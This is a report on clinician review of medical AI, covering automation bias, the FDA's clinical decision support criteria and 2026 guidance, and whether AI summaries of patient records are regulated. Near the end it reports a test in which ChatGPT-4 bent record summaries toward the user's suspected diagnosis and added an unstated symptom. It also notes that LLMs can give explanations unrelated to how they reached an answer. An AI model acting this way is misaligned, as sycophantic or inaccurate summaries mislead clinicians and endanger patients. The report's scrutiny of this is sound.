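# Clinician review of medical AI: regulation, liability and evidence

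## What is a clinician reviewing when software makes a recommendation?

Clinician review is the check that a licensed health professional, such as a doctor or nurse, makes of an AI system's output before it affects a patient's care. Many rules on medical AI depend on this check. Some regulators treat software more leniently when a clinician will look at its advice before acting on it, and hospitals often let AI draft a note provided a doctor reads and signs it. Some programs mark suspicious spots on a scan. Others are large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text and can summarise records, draft notes or suggest diagnoses. Much of this software is clinical decision support (CDS), which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care.

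How much work a review takes depends on what the software shows. A doctor can check a mark on an X-ray by looking at the X-ray. A summary of a sixty-page record is meant to save the doctor from reading the record, but checking the summary means reading all sixty pages.

### What the clinician sees, and what a real check takes

Imaging has the longest history with AI. Radiology accounts for 78% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. The software typically draws a box around a possible tumour on a mammogram, or around a polyp during a colonoscopy, and the clinician looks at the same spot. Confirming or dismissing a box takes seconds. To find a cancer that the software left unmarked, the clinician has to read the whole image as they would without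 the software, which saves no time.

The fullest check is not always the best one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading with the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The trial's reduction is a percentage of workload, so any figure for how many minutes a single check takes is an estimate.

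Predictive tools show a number or a category, such as a 30% chance of readmission or a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% the year before. A clinician can look over the inputs, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and examine the patient within a few minutes, but can't tell from this whether the score is any good. Sánchez describes a sepsis model, already in use, that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A clinician could not detect that weakness at the bedside, because it shows up only in the outcomes of many patients. The hospital has to collect those outcomes, and *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for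 Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) quotes Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, who believes that no US health system can currently validate an algorithm once it is in use.

Suggested diagnoses and treatments usually arrive as text, often with references. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, though that matters less for a count of users than for a claim about accuracy.

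To check an answer based on a guideline or study, a clinician has to open the source and decide whether the patient resembles the patients it covers. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* describes an emergency physician who usually clicks through to the papers. As a rough guess, checking one paper takes five minutes, or longer if the paper does not answer the question. The clinician may also lack the background to judge the answer. About 70% of surgeons' queries to OpenEvidence were on non-surgical topics, where surgeons have less experience to judge the advice by.

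An AI summary is a shortened account of a patient's record written by an AI system. It can add false statements or leave things out, and omissions are harder to catch. A doctor who doubts a statement can look for its source in the record, which might take a minute. An omission gives the doctor no statement to question, so the only complete check is to read the whole record, which could take half an hour or more for a patient with a long history.

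Drafted notes and messages pose a different problem, because the source may be a conversation. An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. By June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals using the Epic record system had adopted one, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Reading the draft takes a minute or two, but unless the software keeps a recording or transcript, the doctor can compare it only with memory, which is more reliable straight after the visit than at the end of a clinic of twenty patients. Clinicians can check a drafted reply to a patient against the patient's question and the record, and a drafted radiology report against the scan. Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses* describes radiologists at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago who review such reports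 and whose review times have fallen.

### How many clinicians use these tools

The most detailed US figures come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. It reports that 81% use AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Of the physicians who answered the question, 72% named at least one use of AI in their practice, and the 81% also includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. In 2023, when the survey had no "unsure" option, 38% named a use, so the like-for-like rise is from 38% to 72%. The figures are self-reported, and the 2026 questionnaire listed 17 possible uses where the earlier one listed 15.

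| Use of AI in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

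The use of AI chart summaries has more than doubled in two years, and more physicians now use them than use AI for diagnosis. These summaries also take longer to check properly than any other AI output.

A newer survey found in November 2026 that more than half of US physicians use AI every day (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). Doximity, the company behind the survey, sells software to physicians, so the number deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the growth in OpenEvidence's traffic.

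Evidence from outside the United States is patchier. Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that 49% used an AI tool for work but only 37% considered such tools trustworthy, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. In the UK, the Royal College of Physicians' *‘The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI’* reports that 69% of 305 physicians surveyed said they use personal access to tools such as ChatGPT for clinical questions. In those cases the hospital may not know there is any AI output to review.

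### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as when a radiologist calls a healthy woman back for tests because the software marked a harmless shadow. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, such as when a radiologist misses a visible tumour that the software did not mark. Both kinds have occurred in experiments, and Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the software was wrong.

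A clinician who accepts a wrong suggestion has not necessarily shown automation bias. For example, some radiologists who miss a tumour that the software also missed would have missed it unaided. To separate the software's influence from ordinary error, researchers need to know how the clinician performs without it. A hospital reviewing a single bad outcome seldom has that comparison.

Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. An override is a clinician's decision not to follow an AI output, and overriding correct advice harms patients too. Sánchez proposes "calibrated reliance" as a middle course, in which clinicians form their own view first, treat the output as one piece of evidence and look into any disagreement. This is a conceptual model, and nobody has yet shown that patients do better when clinicians work this way. It also depends on clinicians having a disagreement to notice, and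 a summary that leaves something out does not give them one.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a man comes to a clinic with a bacterial chest infection. A hospital letter in his record describes a severe reaction to penicillin years ago, but nobody copied it into the allergy list that ordinary prescribing software checks. An LLM summarises the record and omits the allergy. A second tool, which works from the summary, recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The doctor has two minutes to read the summary, sees that the recommendation agrees with the guideline for chest infections, and approves it. The man takes the drug and has a serious allergic reaction.

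The doctor did review the second tool's advice, but comparing it with the guideline would not have exposed the mistake, because amoxicillin is a reasonable choice for a patient with no allergy. The mistake was one step earlier, in the summary that listed no allergies. Reading the letter would have exposed it, but in two minutes the doctor could only skim the sixty pages, at two seconds each. Asking the patient about allergies takes about ten seconds and needs no software. Prescribing amoxicillin was a commission error. If the doctor didn't ask about allergies because the summary listed none, that was also an omission error.

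### Three bodies of law

Product regulation binds the companies that make and sell the tools, and it applies mainly before a sale. It covers medical devices, meaning products, including software, with an intended medical purpose that brings them under device law. In the United States, the FDA enforces it. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the number of AI devices with FDA clearance or approval at over 1,600. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the agency regulates only a subset of health AI as devices. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen says that no federal regulator reviews the vast majority of medical AI. For some clinical decision support (CDS) software, whether the product counts as a device depends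 partly on whether the clinician can examine the basis of its recommendation.

Clearance also does not mean that a tool helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that researchers had evaluated outcomes such as death, illness or readmission for only three of the devices cleared by December 2025.

The FDA often says that it does not regulate the practice of medicine, so its rules generally do not apply to the doctor in the clinic. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties on both the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

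**Professional and facility rules** bind the people and institutions that give care. Doctors answer to a licensing body, in the United States a state medical board, that can take away their licence. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper in which the Federation of State Medical Boards recognises the need to verify the accuracy of AI-generated clinical information. Hospitals answer to accreditors and to the public programmes that pay them. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, has joined an industry coalition in recommending that hospitals monitor their AI tools. Cohen points out that most hospitals take the commission seriously because their income from public insurance depends on accreditation. Boards and accreditors can act before any patient is harmed. They have little direct power over software companies,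 although a hospital can include its own requirements in its contract with the company.

**Liability** law determines who pays after someone is harmed. An injured patient can bring a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer, or sometimes all of them. The usual claim against a clinician is negligence, which courts measure against the standard of care, the level of care a reasonable clinician would give. AI makes that standard less certain, both for clinicians who use it and for those who don't. Handler's account of a 2025 expert report from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* raises the question of whether a patient could one day sue a doctor for *not* using an AI tool that had become standard practice. Physicians seem to feel this uncertainty. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust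 in AI, 31% put clear liability rules first, and that option also had the best average rank.

The man with the penicillin allergy could try to sue the doctor, the hospital and both software companies. The companies would probably reply that they sold the tools on the understanding that a doctor would check the output.

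## How does clinician review affect FDA regulation of medical software?

In the United States, a clinician's review can determine whether the FDA has any say over medical software before a company sells it. The FDA has long treated software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In December 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act. Among other software, the Act excluded clinical decision support that lets clinicians examine the reasons for a recommendation and decide for themselves.

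### The four criteria

The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria, each of which depends on what the maker intends.

1. Images and signals: the software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
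2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints information about the patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Recommendations: it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Independent review: it enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, and the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

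The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29, 2026, explains how the agency currently interprets these criteria. Guidance does not bind the agency or companies, but a developer who departs from it takes a risk.

The FDA draws a fine distinction between medical information and images or patterns. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A radiologist's written report is medical information, but the scan it describes is an image. Software that reads the scan itself is a device, even if a radiologist checks every box it draws on every mammogram. Most of the AI devices the FDA has cleared are for radiology, so the independent-review criterion does not affect the status of most of them.

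The recommendation criterion excludes software that advises patients or their carers, because they are not health professionals. The FDA also interprets "recommendations" as options, so a list of treatments qualifies, ranked or not. A single specific diagnosis or treatment does not qualify, because the agency regards it as directing the clinician's judgement.

The exclusion does not cover software that meets the statutory test for class III, the highest-risk class of device, or software used in making and transfusing blood and blood components to help prevent disease. The health secretary can also end the exclusion for a product, after notice and a comment period, if the secretary finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

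### What the clinician has to be able to see

The FDA recommends that developers meet the independent-review criterion by disclosing four kinds of information in the software or its labelling. The first is the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients. The second is the patient data the software needs, how to obtain them and why they matter. The third is a plain-language summary of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the underlying data, the results of validation studies, and any patient groups in whom performance varies or is untested. The fourth, shown in the output, is the facts about the particular patient that bear on the advice and any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. Developers may use another approach if it lets clinicians review the basis for the advice just as well.

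The FDA's examples show that whether software counts as a device can depend on what it shows the doctor. One tool ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for patients similar to the doctor's patient. It is a device because the doctor cannot open the full study reports and the software does not point out which studies match the patient best. Another tool ranks cancer drugs similarly, but it is not a device because it provides the full reports, summarises the strength of each study, identifies the closest matches and includes the warnings from the drugs' labels. A company could make the depression tool a non-device by changing what it displays, without changing how it ranks treatments.

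A third tool, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails even though its developer discloses to users that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Clinicians can't see which items it took from the record, how the training and validation data differed, or which variables drove the suggestion. The FDA sets no minimum accuracy here, but it wants clinicians to have the validation results so they can decide whether the results are good enough.

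Software for urgent decisions fails the FDA's clinician-review criterion even if it fully discloses the basis for its advice. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review that basis. It also expects automation bias to increase in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. The only study it cites for this is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support. The inference is plausible, but the agency did not draw it from observations of clinicians.

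### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA published a final version of the guidance in September 2022. It revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and again on January 29 to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions. Congress set the criteria by statute, so the agency could change only its interpretation of them.

| Issue | September 2022 | January 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific diagnosis or treatment | Fails the recommendation criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
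| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails in the same way | Enforcement discretion where a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Urgent decisions | Count against the software under both the recommendation and independent-review criteria | Count only under the independent-review criterion |
| Vital signs | Repeated measurements form a pattern | The same, but routine readings from separate visits generally do not |
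| Patient information | What clinicians would normally discuss about a patient | Normal discussion no longer settles the matter; accepted sources must support the information's relevance |
| Explaining the basis | Describe inputs, method and validation | Also describe underlying sources in plain language, and put the most relevant information first |

The largest change is enforcement discretion, a regulator's stated intention not to enforce requirements that legally apply. The FDA applies it to tools that give one answer, but these tools are still legally devices, and the agency could reverse the policy without Congress. A hospital offered software without FDA clearance therefore can't tell from that alone whether the product falls outside device law, benefits from enforcement discretion, or should have gone through FDA review and did not.

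The policy change made sense because, under the 2022 reading, a developer whose software found only one sensible treatment could avoid regulation by adding a worse one and presenting both as a list. But the FDA has not explained how to establish that only one option is appropriate. The closest it comes to a test is an example in which a diagnostic tool names a single diagnosis because the alternatives are "highly improbable".

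Moving urgency to the independent-review criterion matters because the FDA now overlooks a failure of the recommendation criterion but not a failure of independent review. Urgent software fails independent review, so a developer cannot use the single-answer policy to bring an emergency tool to market without FDA oversight.

### The antibiotic tool

In the hypothetical case, a tool read an AI summary of a man's record and recommended amoxicillin for his chest infection. The tool works from text, so it meets the criterion on images and signals. The man's diagnosis, symptoms and past medicines are medical information, as is the treatment guideline. The tool advises a doctor about treatment, but it recommends only one drug, so it fails the recommendation criterion as the FDA interprets it.

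The FDA might use its enforcement discretion and not enforce device requirements for the tool. One of its examples of this policy is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use. The policy covers that software only if one antibiotic is clinically appropriate, and guidelines for chest infections often accept several. A cautious developer would show a ranked list, which meets the criterion without relying on enforcement discretion. Amoxicillin was not appropriate for this patient, and the FDA does not say whether it would judge appropriateness by the data the tool received or by the patient's real history. The inputs in the agency's example do not include allergies, though they may be only illustrative.

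The remaining requirement is independent review. Choosing an antibiotic for a stable patient is not an emergency, so the tool is not ruled out for lack of time to review its recommendation. If it displays the guideline, the summary it worked from and how the man's diagnosis matched the guideline, the doctor could check all of it and find nothing wrong, because none of it mentions his allergy.

Two FDA recommendations apply to that gap. The software's inputs should not omit material information, and its output should show when expected data are missing. Displaying "no allergy information found" would have given the doctor a reason to ask, while treating the missing information as "no allergies" would have concealed the problem. The developer's choice between these designs could matter more to the patient than anything else in the disclosure. Whether the software that wrote the summary is itself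 a device is a separate question.

If the tool also diagnoses the infection by analysing data from spectroscopy, which identifies a substance from the way it absorbs or scatters light, it is a device and the FDA will regulate it. The agency went through its examples at a town hall for industry in March 2026. According to the transcript, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the tool is a device because it now fails the criterion on images and signals. Disclosure and careful checking do not change that. The tool could, however, use a laboratory's finished report naming the bacterium, since a result from a properly used device generally counts as medical information. The extra data might well improve the choice of drug, but would not address the allergy.

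### Long-term risk, 24-hour risk and a sepsis alert

The FDA treats two similar heart-risk tools differently because of the time frame of their predictions. The first predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. It gives a single score, and the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it. The second does the same thing but predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA will regulate it as a device, no matter how openly the developer explains the calculation.

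Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, said at the agency's town hall that the 24-hour tool fails independent review because the clinician has too little time to consider the basis for the score. Deoras added that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not always fail. The agency has offered no other cut-off, so the developer of a 72-hour tool has to base its case on the decision the clinician faces. Other examples in the guidance follow the same distinction. Software that sends patients with chronic back pain to physiotherapy or a surgeon may benefit from enforcement discretion, but software that does this for back pain after an injury may not.

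The FDA regulates sepsis alerts as medical devices. Its example is software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis or stroke, and sounds an alarm. This software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision, so it fails both the recommendation and the independent-review criteria, and the single-answer policy does not apply. The alarm itself does not make the software a device. Deoras said that an alert can fall outside device law if the recommendation behind it meets all the criteria, and that use in acute or intensive care does not settle the matter either. A reminder that a patient is due for breast screening is also an alert, but it does not require urgent action.

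This approach makes sense for sepsis, because if the clinician has no time to judge the software, somebody else should judge it beforehand. But lack of time is only one obstacle to review. More time at the bedside would not have exposed the weakness of the sepsis model that did poorly in outside testing. The same is true of a long-term heart score that exaggerates the risk for some groups of patients. The clinician can learn of that fault only from a validation study that the developer ran on similar patients.

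### LLMs and usability tests

Someone asked at the town hall how the independent-review criterion applies to LLMs. Deoras replied that LLM-based software may meet the criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations, and referred developers to the disclosure advice in the guidance. So LLM-based software may qualify for the exemption under the same test as other software.

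The answer leaves open what the "basis" of an LLM's recommendation is. It could mean the evidence that supports the advice, such as a guideline or a trial. An LLM can supply that by linking to the right passage, which a doctor can compare with the advice. It could also mean the steps by which the software arrived at the advice for this patient. The FDA writes that a clear view of how the software applied its logic to the patient will help the clinician, but an LLM is much worse at providing this than at citing evidence. It can write a fluent explanation that does not match how it produced the answer. A developer who relies on citations alone therefore has a reasonable but uncertain argument under the guidance.

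Another questioner asked what evidence would show that clinicians can review a product adequately. The FDA notes in the guidance that some developers may need usability testing, in which typical users try the software. Deoras said the agency doesn't recommend specific tests, though it may ask for test results if it doubts that a product meets the criterion. Developers who want to test whether doctors can spot a wrong recommendation therefore have to decide for themselves how many doctors to include, which errors to plant and what score counts as a pass.

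### Does anyone have to do the review?

Under the criterion Congress wrote, software qualifies if its maker intends it to enable independent review and does not intend clinicians to rely primarily on its advice. The criterion does not require any clinician to open the sources. On a plain reading, software would stay outside device law even if only one doctor in a hundred clicked the link to the guideline, inputs and validation study.

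The FDA does not have to accept a company's account of what its product is for. Under its general rules on intended use, it can infer purpose from the product's design, its advertising and the circumstances of its sale. A company that sold its tool as a way for doctors to stop reading guidelines would weaken its own case. The FDA also considers how clinicians are likely to behave. It excludes urgent uses, whatever the maker intended, because it expects that a hurried clinician won't have time to review the advice.

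The FDA does not apply that prediction to the ordinary clinic. Its guidance depends on whether the decision is urgent, and in its examples of acceptable software, the agency assumes that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training". The doctor in the penicillin case had two minutes. The FDA would have considered that too short for independent review if the patient had been having a stroke, but because the patient had a chest infection, it would assume that the doctor had enough time, and no one would check.

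The exemption also leaves the FDA with no routine way to find out if doctors gradually stop reading the sources behind a popular tool. A company decides for itself whether its software meets the criteria, although it can ask the FDA for a view. Makers of exempt software also don't have to report the injuries and malfunctions that device makers must report to the agency.

There are still serious arguments for the exemption. Much of this software works like a reference book. It matches a patient to a guideline, warns that two drugs interact or reminds a nurse that a test is due, and the FDA does not review textbooks. The user is a licensed professional who is responsible for the decision. Requiring clearance would add cost and delay to tools that are mostly useful and low in risk, and developers would be slower to update them when guidelines change. Clearance would also provide less assurance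 than it seems to, because researchers have tested few cleared AI devices for their effect on patient outcomes. The exemption also gives companies a reason to show their evidence, because doing so lets them avoid regulation.

These arguments are strongest where a clinician can check the basis in seconds, as with a drug-interaction warning that links to the drug's label. They are weaker for the cancer tool that ranks drugs from a database of studies. Reading twelve studies at roughly five minutes each would take an hour, so a doctor is unlikely to do the review even with everything needed for it. The FDA could, without new legislation, narrow the gap between what clinicians can review and what they do review by describing a convincing usability test. Developers of online tools can already count how often clinicians open a source and how often they depart from the advice, but the FDA does not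 call for those counts in its guidance.

### Supervision of software that remains a device

The FDA has begun to treat clinician supervision as a matter of degree for software regulated as a medical device. On August 18, 2026, it released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. The agency stresses on its introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. In the paper, the FDA asks the public 26 questions.

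The FDA's discussion paper centres on a grid for judging risk. The first axis measures what the software does, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four positions: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The FDA would expect more evidence for products higher on the grid, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions.

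Clinician supervision lowers a product's place on the first axis but doesn't change the consequences of an error. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, an alert from the law firm Crowell, reports the FDA's view that prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar levels of supervision. Clinicians usually have time to change a wrong antibiotic, but a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient who has bleeding in the brain.

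Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm. Supervision lowers the probability that an error reaches the patient, but how much has to be measured, and a supervisor who approves nearly everything lowers it very little. A developer who claims the supervised position on the grid should have to show that supervisors catch errors.

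The FDA suggests that software for patients may carry more risk than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It also suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" to a strongly worded instruction does not make the instruction less directive. According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge a chatbot over a realistic conversation, because a conversation that starts with general information can end with an instruction.

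The grid would apply to products that draft radiology reports. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which write preliminary findings from chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. In 2026 the FDA gave both a breakthrough designation, which can speed up development and FDA review but does not permit sale. Because they analyse images, the radiologist's review cannot exempt them from device law, but it could affect how much evidence their makers have to produce.

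### Testing software as if it were a doctor

To gather that evidence, the FDA is considering a competency-based approach modeled on medical training. It would start with examinations, followed by practice in more realistic conditions and continued checks in use. Testing every question a user might put to a generative model is impossible, just as no doctor is tested on every case they might meet. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, as patients or clinicians will use it, rather than the underlying model alone.

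The examinations, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would cover up to ten elements, depending on the product. Several of the elements Innolitics lists from the paper concern the relationship between software and clinician. One tests whether the software indicates when it is uncertain and defers to a clinician when it should. Another, on communication, includes automation bias, so a product could score lower if the way it presents advice encourages uncritical acceptance. For software that carries out tasks in several steps, the FDA would look for human checkpoints before any irreversible action.

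The next step is clinical confirmation, by one or more of five methods. Developers could run the software on past patients' data, run it alongside real care with its output hidden from clinicians, use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Running the software with its output hidden measures its accuracy safely but doesn't show what clinicians would do with the output. To learn whether supervision works, developers have to let clinicians see some wrong answers, and a test with actors is probably the safest way to do that.

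For questions with no single correct answer, the agency suggests comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". It also considers that an LLM could serve as the expert who marks the answers, provided that it is independent of the company and of the model's developer. After a product reaches the market, independent clinicians might review samples of its real outputs. Unlike checking each output before it affects a patient, this review comes too late to protect the patients in the sample, but it can measure how often the software is wrong and detect a decline over time.

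### What the commenters dispute

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

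One point of contention is which software the FDA's grid should cover. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports judging software by its independence and the consequences of error. It wants the FDA to refine the grid and exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. However, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA's paper does not explain when a generative AI function counts as a device. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) adds that the paper mentions clinical decision support (CDS) only in a footnote.

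An LLM tool for clinicians could give both exempt and regulated answers in the same conversation. It could be exempt when it answers a doctor's question with a ranked list and its sources, but then respond to a follow-up by naming one drug to give immediately. The January guidance would put that second answer under device law if the situation is urgent, and the August grid would place it higher because it directs an action. The FDA has not said how a developer should treat such a product.

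Commentators also disagree about when companies should produce their evidence. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a study before launch measures one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The change would also save its clients money. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them in practice. Monitoring also depends on someone noticing and reporting errors, and the reviewing clinician may miss an error when the software's advice looks reasonable.

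Lawyers disagree about whether these proposals need new legislation. Lenz thinks that only the ideas for monitoring after sale might need new powers. The proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, in Lenz's view, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. The Mondaq analysis of the paper's terminology, however, concludes that the approach would almost certainly require changes to the statute. Before the paper appeared, Al-Faruque (2025) had reported, in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways.

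According to Covington, developers still cannot tell from the paper how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said that the goal is formal guidance, some broad and some on particular topics. That may take a while. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

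## Are AI summaries of patient records regulated?

AI summaries of patient records are mostly not regulated as medical devices. Regulators in Great Britain and Australia leave software outside device law if it only condenses what a clinician said or wrote and a clinician reviews the result. In the United States, the FDA treats many summaries the same way. Sweden's regulator has interpreted the European Union's rules more strictly.

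Summaries are hard to classify because they usually recommend nothing. Classification under device law depends on a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and a line like "asthma, two admissions in 2024" only repeats the record. But software that turns sixty pages into one leaves out most of the record, so it selects what the doctor will know about the patient. Both tools in the hypothetical case steered the doctor towards amoxicillin, one by recommending it and the other by omitting the penicillin allergy, but only the first appears to make a recommendation.

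### Summaries in the FDA's guidance

In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries", such as discharge papers, among the functions that meet its recommendation criterion. A summary tool is therefore exempt if it also meets the other three criteria, including independent review. One of the FDA's two examples is a tool that reads the record and suggests assessments before discharge, such as a pain assessment. The other gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up steps to help a clinician prepare discharge papers after an operation. Neither tool condenses a patient's history, as most people would now expect an AI summary to do.

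The FDA does not count software that only displays or prints medical information as clinical decision support (CDS), and such software falls under separate exclusions. An LLM summary does more than display the record, but it may contain no recommendation whose basis a doctor could review. The FDA does not say how the independent-review criterion applies to such summaries.

In a third example, which is closer to current products, the software takes findings that a radiologist has already made from an image and drafts a summary for the report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The clinician should review, revise and finalise the draft. The FDA lists this as an example of enforcement discretion for tools that give a single answer.

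If the same software also analyses the image to produce the findings or take measurements, the FDA will regulate it as a device, because Congress kept image analysis within device law. The draft report and the radiologist's check of it could be identical with or without image analysis. But when the software only summarises the radiologist's findings, the radiologist has to read the scan first and can compare the draft with those findings. When the software analyses the image, the radiologist may have no findings of their own to compare it with.

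The tool also becomes a regulatory priority if its diagnosis uses information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. This could be hard to avoid with an LLM, because its diagnosis may reflect training text that the developer cannot trace.

The guidance contains no example of an ambient scribe. The closest example is software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough or of recited sentences, which is a device because it analyses a signal from the body. A scribe that analysed the patient's voice for signs of illness would also be analysing such a signal, but one that only turns speech into words probably is not.

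### The "roadmap" argument

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan made the best-known criticism of the FDA's position in a January 2024 *JAMA* viewpoint. The FDA had published the previous version of its guidance two months before ChatGPT came out. In a passage quoted by the University of Maryland School of Medicine, where Goodman and Morgan work, they call that guidance an unintentional "roadmap" for avoiding device regulation. They reasoned that the FDA had concentrated on software that predicts a disease or gives its numerical likelihood, whereas an LLM summary is general prose. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) quotes them as expecting that many summarising LLMs "could meet device-exemption criteria" if developers implemented them carefully.

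They also argued that accuracy is not enough, because there are many accurate ways to summarise the same record. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes how Goodman tested ChatGPT-4 on a small sample of de-identified documents. Given the same discharge documents and prompt, the model's summaries varied in which conditions they listed and which parts of the history they emphasised. Its summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also changed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia. Goodman calls this sycophancy, where the model shapes its answer to what the user seems to expect. This matters for clinician review because a doctor who already suspects pneumonia may get a summary that supports the suspicion, and then treat the summary as evidence.

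In another test, a chest X-ray report listed chills and a dry cough as the reasons for the scan, and the model's summary added "fever". Those three symptoms together are typical of pneumonia, so the addition could lead a doctor to a diagnosis they would not otherwise have made.

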